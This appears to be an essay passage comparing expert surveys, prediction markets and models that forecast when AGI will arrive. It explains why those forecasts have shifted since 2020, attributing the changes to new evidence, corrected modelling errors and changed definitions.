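The medians range from 2027 to 2098, but averaging them would be a mistake because they refer to different events. A company could replace its programmers decades before machines could do every surgeon's and plumber's job. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it down should expect later dates than the project gives.

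Participants in the AI Futures Project's 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for machines that beat people at every cognitive task, twelve years before the AI Impacts median for HLMI. Part of that gap might be because only HLMI includes physical tasks. But some people who agree on a definition still disagree about the date. Zvi uses the AI Futures Project's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher but gives it somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

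### What has changed since 2020

| Method | Around 2020 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, HLMI | 2061 (2016 survey) | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, FAOL | 2136 (2016 survey) | 2098 |
| Metaculus, general AI | About 50 years away | October 2032 |
| Model of computation | 2052 (Cotra) | 2030 (a later model with updated growth rates) |
| Davidson's base rate | 8% by 2036 | 4.6% by 2036 |

The older Metaculus figure comes from the RAND guide. The base rate is the only estimate that now gives AGI a lower probability than before, because its only new input is that another few years have passed without AGI.

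New evidence is the most plausible cause of the shift in the AI Impacts surveys, because the largest part of it came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Changed definitions can't explain the shift, since the surveys kept almost the same wording throughout. The estimate from the model of computation changed mainly because one input, Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, was faulty, while the model's structure hardly changed.

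Definitions matter more for the AI Futures Project, whose headline milestone has changed from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder and then to a Superhuman AI Researcher. In August 2026 it decided that all its forecasts would assume the fastest technically feasible progress. Until then, it had said that it allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of its members were assuming there would be none. Its headline dates from before and after that decision can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

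New evidence justified some of the shift towards earlier dates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also judged his own March 2025 forecasts too slow. But these were all short-range forecasts.

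The 2016 survey also makes the overall shift look steadier than it was. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, half of the respondents put the 50% date before 2040, slightly earlier than the AI Impacts median today. Their definition was easier to meet, but the comparison suggests that experts had not always believed in a date as late as 2061. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviews five groups of experts and finds that all of them shortened their estimates in recent years. It considers none of the forecasts especially reliable, and thinks they neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

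Several forecasts have moved later. If the RAND guide is right that in 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in about five years, their date has since moved back by about two years. The survey date for full automation of labour also moved later between 2016 and 2022. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his colleagues were writing *AI 2027*.

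The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A year after the group lowered its estimate of help from AI, METR's November report found far more of that help than the new model predicted. The 2025 revision, which looked like a correction, may therefore have been a mistake.

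Lifland's experience is similar. For *AI 2027*, his model's estimate for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he forecast 2030 to allow for unknown errors in the model. By August 2026, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made his new forecast later for the same reason, though by less. The next surprise was in the opposite direction, and his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved earlier, from about 2030 to 2027.

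Unknown errors are therefore a better reason to widen a forecast than to move it later. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, came closer to widening his. His model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the probability of a date after 2035. But he widened only the late side, and a forecaster who doesn't know which way her model is wrong should also raise the chance of very early dates.

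Whenever a forecaster changes a date, she should record whether the cause was new evidence, a corrected mistake or a new definition. If the definition changed, she should also recalculate her old forecast using the new definition, so that readers can see how much of the change came from the new definition.
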